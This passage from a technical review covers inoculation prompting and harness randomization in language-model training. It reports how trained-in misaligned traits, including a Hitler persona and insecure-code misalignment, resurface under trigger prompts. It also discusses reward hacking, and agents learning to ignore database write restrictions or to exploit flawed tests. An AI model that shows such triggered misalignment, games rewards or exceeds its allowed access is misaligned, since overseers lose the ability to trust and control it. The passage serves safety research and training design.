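The unwanted trait remains in the model under either explanation. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against five sets of bad advice in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. On average, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned with no system prompt, compared with 48.1% with the inoculation prompt, which described the model as a malicious, evil assistant.

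Avoiding that prompt may not be enough, because Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts can have a similar effect. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same inoculation prompt. The copies gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described the model as "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or a direct, honest assistant. The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers with the same system prompts.

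Prompts with the opposite meaning can work too. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. A model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in that format. The researchers also trained ten copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one copy, which they excluded. With no system prompt, four of the other nine never gave the name and three gave it at most 1% of the time.

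With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, compared with the original 31%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from zero to 90% across copies, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back. Broader misalignment changed less. It was 11% without inoculation, 6% in the inoculated copies with no system prompt, and 13% in those copies with the inoculation prompt. A second inoculation prompt, about giving answers a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, left fewer triggers, and the name returned only under very similar prompts.

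Varying the wording of the training prompts does not prevent the problem. Betley and colleagues' educational requests for insecure code varied in both wording and stated reason, and training on them had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on this data. Misalignment was near zero on the standard questions but averaged 7.1% when the questions were placed in a similar classroom framing, even though that framing included a statement that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o showed only 0.3%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used several phrasings built around a special token. Misalignment was still higher when the prompt mentioned quarantine than under the default prompt, rising from 0.21 to 0.51 on one evaluation and from 0.17 to 0.37 on the other.

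Evaluators cannot reliably tell from a prompt's wording whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon and colleagues tested whether triggers could be predicted better from the similarity of the prompts' text or of the activations they produce just before the model responds. For emergent misalignment, activation similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a prompt's strength as a trigger in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity. In a separate test with capital letters, text similarity was useless, while activation similarity reached about 0.9 in both models. The researchers reported results for the layer with the highest correlation, which probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat.

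### Training on the model's own outputs and reasoning

In Anthropic's RL, unlike in these experiments, the model learns from its own outputs, and those outputs include reasoning. Both differences might make inoculation safer. Dubiński and colleagues tested them using SFT on 6,000 trivia questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully.

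If a model wrote the wrong answers itself under the inoculation prompt, the prompt should already account for nearly everything in them. The model would therefore learn almost nothing from training on unfiltered answers, so the researchers discarded every answer containing a word beginning with "a".

| Model trained | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
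|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, after reasoning that the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved its rate of misalignment under the inoculation prompt. No misalignment appeared under a harmless prompt of similar form or one with the opposite meaning. In a related experiment, the same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B, so it is not a dependable remedy.

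The reasoning traces explain only part of DeepSeek's improvement. Most of the drop, from 18.4% to 6.3%, occurred with the reasoning removed from the examples. Those examples still contained empty reasoning markers, and their answers came from a model that had reasoned first, so either could have contributed. Including the reasoning halved the 6.3% rate. Reasoning had a weaker effect in Qwen3-32B.

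These results may partly explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's RL. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and used them for SFT, misalignment remained, especially when the model acted as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that reward hacking is easier to inoculate against than insecure code or a Nazi persona, because models associate it less strongly with malice. But they did not test RL, and the reduction of 75% to 90% was measured without the inoculation prompt, so it does not measure what happens when a user writes something similar.

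### When to use the method and what to test

Inoculation prompting is useful when a developer can describe the unwanted trait but cannot remove it from the data or correct the grader that rewards it. Training on clean data alone would be better if there were enough of it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* tested an improved version of inoculation prompting on six pairs of traits, and the unwanted trait still appeared more often under ordinary prompts than it did after training only on clean examples.

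When a few clean examples are available, developers can use the improved version, which adds the inoculation prompt to the mixed examples and shows the clean ones under a variety of ordinary prompts. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. The models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than with ordinary inoculation. If the developer is unsure whether an example is clean, inoculating it is safer. Treating bad examples as clean made the unwanted trait noticeably more common, while inoculating clean examples had little effect on it.

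The method is riskier if outsiders can write the system prompt. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to show the unwanted behaviour on request. Africa and Holmes replace the English prompt with a new token, train the token to represent the trait, and delete it before deployment so that users cannot type it. In a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, typing the English request made 32% of answers misaligned when training had used the improved English method, and 0.1% when it had used the token. The token worked less well on other tasks. It failed against flattery and harassment, and one model lost part of the wanted trait. It also offers little protection once someone has the model's weights.

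Before training, the developer should measure how strongly the prompt brings out both the unwanted trait and the wanted one in the original model. A prompt that also produces the wanted trait is a poor choice. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that accompanying traits weakened more when the training code also trained the model to predict the text of the inoculation prompt.

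The developer should then train comparison models on the same data with no added prompt, with a fixed irrelevant prompt, and with many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt. If the irrelevant prompt works as well as the inoculation prompt, or if the wanted trait returns in the model trained with rephrasings, conditionalization probably explains part of the result.

The developer should test the finished model for both traits under the prompts that operators will use. For the unwanted trait, the tests should also include the exact inoculation prompt, harmless prompts with the same sentence structure, prompts with the opposite meaning, and prompts that produce similar activations. The developer should run the same prompts on the original model, because it may also misbehave when told to be evil. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because the same harmless prompt had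 no effect on some inoculated copies of GPT-4.1 but brought back the Hitler persona in 90% of another copy's responses.

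## Varying the supervision context during training

If a model can come to depend on any feature that stays constant in training, an obvious precaution is to vary that feature. Roboticists did this before chat models existed. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images. Simulated images don't look quite like real ones, so they randomized the textures, lighting and camera positions. The network could not rely on any one appearance, and it located real objects accurately enough for a robot to pick them up.

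Language-model researchers applied a similar idea to prompts in 2021. Wei, Bosma and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset used to train the model FLAN. Sanh, Webson and colleagues trained the model T0 on prompts from many contributors and found that using more prompts per dataset generally made results on new tasks better and less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Developers of agents now vary the whole harness during training.

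### The toy model with a varied template

In the toy model from the first section, every training example had the template, so the data determined only sums of weights. Suppose half of the examples now lack the template, both halves contain harmful and benign requests, and the right response never depends on the template. With the same target logits as before, the data give four equations.

| Request | Template | Equation |
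|---|---|---|
| Benign | Absent | b₀ = −4 |
| Benign | Present | b₀ + b₁ = −4 |
| Harmful | Absent | b₀ + b₂ = 4 |
| Harmful | Present | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 4 |

The data alone now allow only one solution, b₀ = −4, b₁ = 0, b₂ = 8 and b₃ = 0, so the output does not depend on the template. Examples without the template need not make up half of the data, but if there are very few, a penalty on large weights can outweigh them.

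Training must include both harmful and benign requests without the template. Suppose a developer removes the template only from benign examples. The third equation no longer applies, so b₂ and b₃ need only add up to 8, and the penalty on squared weights makes each of them 4. The logit for a harmful request without the template is then −4 + 4 = 0, so the model refuses 50% of such requests, down from 88.1% when every training example had the template. In this model, varying the context only for benign requests makes refusal of harmful ones more dependent on the template.

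Operators will also use formats that no training example contained. The section on chat templates used a version of the toy model in which the refusal logit in format f is s + w_f, where s acts in every format and w_f only in that one. If training on F formats brings the logit to 4 in all of them, the smallest squared weights have

s = 4F/(F + 1)

In a new format, only s acts.

| Formats in training | s | Harmful requests refused in a new format |
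|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 95.3% |
| 9 | 3.60 | 97.3% |
| 33 | 3.88 | 98.0% |

Training on more formats helps, with diminishing returns. But the calculation assumes that training succeeds in every format, however many there are, and with a limited training budget it may not.

### What developers vary

Almost any part of the supervision setup can change while the task stays the same.

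| Feature | Possible variation |
|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase or translate the instructions, or cut them to one line |
| Chat template | Use different role markers, or plain text |
| System prompt | Put the same rules in a product description or a role-play |
| Tool schema | Rename the tools, or add extra tools that do nothing |
| History layout | Show every earlier step, only recent steps, or a summary |
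| Grader | Alternate between judges, or between a judge and a program |

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes varying the supervision context at two stages. When preparing training data, the developers rewrite tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates without changing what the tools do. Tests of the finished code determine success, so the same task can run under any equivalent harness. The developers also add faults such as missing software packages, commands that fail temporarily and truncated output, so that the model learns to keep working despite them.

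The KAT developers run RL with harnesses that differ in how the model calls tools, how much history it sees, and how much planning the harness does for it. One of them, mini-swe-agent, has simple control flow and never compresses the history, which gives a cleaner training signal. Others, including Claude Code and Codex, are closer to what customers use and often shorten or rearrange the history. The developers call this domain randomization, and argue that the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways.

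*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *CHART* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot trained it with harness configurations built from interchangeable parts, to avoid overfitting to one tool schema or system prompt. The model still depends on seeing its earlier reasoning. The website i-SCOOP reports that Moonshot trained it with that reasoning preserved in the history, and that quality drops sharply if a harness doesn't pass all of it back. Some of the drop may occur because the model has lost useful information, but varying tools and system prompts did not prepare it for this change in the history.

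Developers can also train models separately in different harnesses and then merge them. DeepSeek did this with checkpoints from RL runs and started the next runs from the merged model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

### Mixed results from mixed harnesses

Scores in unfamiliar harnesses rise during some training runs that vary the harness. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL with four small, modular harnesses. The model's average score on DeepSWE in three other harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed. RL in a single harness might also have raised those scores, so the increase does not show how much the variation contributed.

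A more controlled experiment found almost no benefit. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an SFT version of Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four coding harnesses. They tested two ways of calculating the reward signal. The first, which *ClawGym II* (2026) also uses, compares each attempt only with others at the same task in the same harness. The second compares attempts across harnesses, so a success in an easy harness can count against a failure in a hard one.

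In the four training harnesses, the two methods raised the share of solved tasks by an estimated 0.48 and 0.77 points. In a fifth harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, and neither was statistically significant. The average difference between the best and worst training harness was 7.13 points, so the choice of harness affected performance far more than the RL did. However, the models solved only about 6% of tasks and learned mainly from a fixed set of recordings. Replacing the recordings with new ones halfway through one additional run did not clearly help either. The experiment shows that adding harnesses does not guarantee transfer, but it is weak evidence about large RL runs in which a capable model keeps generating new attempts.

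### CHART and the habit of searching in parallel

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon studied how one learned habit spreads between harnesses. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to answer questions by searching the web, with up to five turns per question and up to five searches per turn. A turn with more than one search counted as parallel. Parallel search saves time because the agent does not have to wait for one result before requesting the next.

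Only the system prompt differed between harnesses. The researchers used Claude Code to write 33 prompts, of which 19 asked for parallel search or presented it as part of an agent framework. They called the other 14 cue-free, although some hinted at parallel search with advice such as "batch your queries". Another 12 prompts, never used in training, stated how many searches the agent could make per turn but did not recommend a strategy.

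The reward for an answer was

r = r_correct + 0.1 × r_format

where a language-model judge set r_correct to 1 or 0, and r_format depended on whether the answer followed the required format. Nothing in the reward mentioned parallel search. The agent could learn the habit only if parallel searching led to more correct answers.

The training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question, here 16, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose eight answers use parallel search and six of them are correct, while three of the eight serial answers are correct. Ignoring the format reward, the group average is 9/16, or about 0.56. The parallel answers average 0.75, about 0.19 above the group average, and the serial answers average 0.375, about 0.19 below it, so training makes parallel search more likely. If all or none of the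 16 answers use parallel search, the group doesn't contain this comparison.

After training with one system prompt, the agent searched in parallel on 91% of turns under that prompt. Under other prompts that asked for or suggested parallel search, it did so on 45% of turns, compared with 37% for the untrained model. Under prompts that did neither, it did so on 2%, compared with 5% for the untrained model. The habit had therefore barely spread to other prompts.

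### Rotating the harnesses

Zhang and colleagues developed a training schedule called CHART because mixing more prompts into training did not solve the problem. CHART trains the agent on a few harnesses at a time and replaces each one once the agent has learned the habit there.

1. Training starts with N active harnesses. Each group of 16 answers uses one of them.
2. Every 20 steps, the researchers measure the share of parallel turns in each harness on 50 questions.
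3. A harness at 85% or more graduates and leaves the window.
4. Its replacement is the harness closest to 60% among those that have not graduated, within a band from 40% to 80%. If none falls in that band, the one with the highest rate enters.

For example, suppose the model gives parallel answers 88%, 74% and 65% of the time in the active harnesses, and 76%, 55% and 10% of the time in the waiting ones. The harness at 88% graduates, and the one at 55% replaces it because most of its groups will contain both parallel and serial answers to compare. The harness at 10% would provide few parallel answers, but its rate may rise as the model carries the habit over from the other harnesses, and it can enter later.

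The table compares CHART with fixed pools after 200 training steps.

| Harnesses in training | Parallel turns, cue-free prompts in the pool | Parallel turns, held-out prompts | Correct answers, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5% | 2% | 35.8% |
| 1, fixed | 2% | 0% | 40.6% |
| 3, fixed | 8% | 2% | 49.6% |
| 5, fixed | 7% | 2% | 47.9% |
| 9, fixed | 13% | 5% | 43.3% |
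| 33, fixed | 1% | 0% | 33.8% |
| 1, rotating | 34% | 71% | 39.2% |
| 3, rotating | 65% | 89% | 51.3% |
| 5, rotating | 91% | 99% | 50.6% |
| 9, rotating | 7% | 3% | 41.4% |

No fixed pool exceeded 5% on the held-out prompts, while rotation with a window of three reached 89%. In that run, 12 harnesses graduated, so the agent trained on at most 15 of the 33. It still searched in parallel at least 80% of the time on 23 of the 33, including at least eight it had never trained on. After 60 more steps, it searched in parallel on essentially every turn, with both the pool and the held-out prompts.

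Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of fixed pools to the training budget, which is 32 groups per step. With three harnesses, each gets about ten groups per step. That is enough for the model to learn the habit quickly, but then no serial answers remain for comparison. With 33 harnesses, each gets about one group per step, and the habit never becomes established in any of them. Rotation keeps the number of groups per harness high and brings in new harnesses before the serial answers disappear. With a window of nine harnesses, each got only three or four groups per step, and only four harnesses graduated during the run.

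The budget may not be the whole explanation, because the pools also differed in composition. The smaller fixed pools contained only harnesses in which the untrained model already searched in parallel fairly often, whereas the pool of 33 included many in which it almost never did. Another experiment in the paper suggests that composition matters. When the researchers kept a window of three but chose the replacements at random, parallel search on held-out prompts fell to 8% and accuracy to 30.6%, worse than with no rotation. The random replacements tended to be harnesses with almost no parallel search.

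The method was also sensitive to other settings, so a developer who copied only the general idea of rotation could easily miss the benefit. Stopping the rotation after 100 steps and continuing with the same harnesses left parallel search on held-out prompts at 7%. Letting a harness graduate as soon as a running estimate reached the threshold, instead of waiting for the next test, also gave 7%. The delay apparently helps because training on a harness continues past 85% until the habit is firmly established.

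Getting the agent to use parallel search more widely did not always make it more accurate. On held-out prompts, the window of three used parallel search far more often than the fixed pool of three but was only 1.7 points more accurate. The window of one used parallel search on 71% of turns but was about 10 points less accurate than that fixed pool. The window of three had a clearer advantage on a product-search task with new questions and a new search tool, where it was 5.6 points more accurate than the best fixed pool.

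All this evidence concerns one model, one behaviour and changes to the system prompt, mostly after 200 steps. The nine-harness results suggest that separate runs may also differ considerably. The fixed and rotating runs started with the same nine harnesses and differed only in four later replacements, yet the agent reached 80% parallel search on 16 of the 33 prompts in one run and on seven in the other.

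### Larger pools can work if developers choose them well

*HarnessBandit* (Wei, Tu and colleagues, 2026) helps show when a fixed mixture fails. It trained a model with 2 billion parameters on office and coding tasks in six harnesses. When every batch mixed all six, the model scored 0.331 on PinchBench, which tests new tasks in one of those harnesses. The untrained model scored 0.330. A mixture of two harnesses reached 0.493, and a scheduler that used one harness per step reached 0.506. The scheduler was also the only method to beat the untrained model's average score in an unfamiliar harness.

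The scheduler favours harnesses that give varied rewards and produce weight updates that agree with those from other harnesses. It used the six harnesses about equally, between 21 and 32 times each, so using them in rotation might have worked nearly as well, though Wei and colleagues did not test that. The six-harness mixture scored zero on writing tasks, which accounts for part of its poor result.

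Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, got good results with a fixed pool of harnesses. They divided the harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the tool results, the handling of history and the workflow. Each part had three versions, and from the 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses they chose 18 in which each version appears six times and every pair of versions from different parts appears twice. This is the smallest set with such balance, because a set in which each pair appeared once would have only nine harnesses, and five parts with three versions each require at least 1 + 5 × 2 = 11.

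The table shows the share of general agent tasks that Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed after the same amount of RL with different pools.

| Training harnesses | Tasks completed, new combinations of parts | Tasks completed, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3% | 39.0% |
| 3, covering every version | 48.8% | 43.8% |
| 18, balanced | 52.8% | 45.4% |
| 18, random | 47.9% | 42.8% |

Training on three well-chosen harnesses worked slightly better here than training on 18 random ones. Training on a balanced set of 18 also worked better than training on all 243, even though the full set included the combinations used for testing.

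The success of this fixed pool is hard to reconcile with a simple rule about groups per harness. Bai and colleagues used 16 groups per step for 18 harnesses, slightly less than one each, about the same ratio as in the pool of 33 that failed at Amazon. The outcomes may differ because Bai and colleagues measured general task success. An agent can sometimes succeed and sometimes fail in any harness, so most harnesses provide a useful comparison. Parallel search, by contrast, was so rare under some prompts that there was little to compare. If this is right, dilution is most serious for behaviours that a model seldom shows in many of the training contexts, though no experiment has tested this directly.

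### Choosing the variations

Before adding a context, a developer can sample the untrained model in it and check how often the model shows the desired behaviour. The model will learn little at first from contexts where it always or never does. During training, it helps to track how many groups of attempts in each context still include both good and bad ones. If that number falls because the model has learned the behaviour, the developer can replace the context with another. If the model never showed the behaviour, it may need a few SFT examples before RL can have any effect.

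Varied training does not necessarily reduce performance much in the original harness. Bai and colleagues found that a larger model lost only 0.19 points there, and gained 10.5 points on new combinations of parts and 3.6 points in Claude Code. A company that controls its only harness may still prefer to keep deployment close to training. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) takes this approach, stating that the deployment harness must provide the interfaces and support the model has learned to use. A company that does this has to retest the model, and perhaps retrain it, when it changes the harness.

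Some features must still affect the model's behaviour after training. Suppose one system prompt lets an agent write to a database and another lets it only read. If the developer treats this difference as superficial and rewards finishing the task in both cases, the agent learns to ignore the restriction, just as the toy model learned to ignore the template. Training should include both prompts but penalise writing when the prompt forbids it. The agent must also learn to respond to markers that separate the user's instructions from text in a tool result, and to warnings in tool descriptions about when a tool is unsafe. Developers can rename a tool at random, but if they change what it does, they should also change which actions count as correct.

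The developer also needs to test the model in contexts that never appear in training. New combinations of familiar parts are the easiest test, and the gains above were about three times as large there as in Claude Code. Complete harnesses from other developers are a harder test. Amazon's held-out prompts came from the same model that wrote the training prompts, so they may resemble the training prompts more than real customers' prompts would. A held-out context is no longer an independent test once the developer uses it to choose between checkpoints or adjust the mixture.

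### Failures that variation may not fix

The harness experiments above measured task success or parallel search, so they do not show that varying the harness makes refusals or limits on an agent's access more reliable. The toy model shows how refusals could become more dependent on context if only harmless tasks appear in varied contexts. DeShortcut-Align provides the closest evidence on refusals. Blocking the chat template in part of the training made refusals more common when the template was absent.

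Varying some features also can't be expected to remove a model's dependence on features that stayed constant, as Kimi K3's sensitivity to missing reasoning illustrates. Developers will vary the features they think of, but most of the cues that SURF and TURF found in Tülu 3 were ones nobody would have thought to vary. Searching for such cues and then balancing the data is more practical than trying to randomize everything in advance.

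If the grader varies during training and the model can tell which one is active, it may learn a separate habit for each. Otherwise, it learns what the graders reward on average, including any mistake that most of them share, as happened with Yue and Vance's majority vote of five judges. Varying the grader may also do little against reward-seeking if the model can predict what each grader will reward.

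Variation can spread bad behaviour as well as good. Amazon's agent learned to search in parallel by default because this earned reward across many harnesses. If the tests in a coding environment have a flaw, the same process could teach an agent to exploit it in every harness. Similarly, rephrasing inoculation prompts often restored the unwanted trait too. Developers should look for reward hacking in a single harness, and correct the grader, before they train across many.
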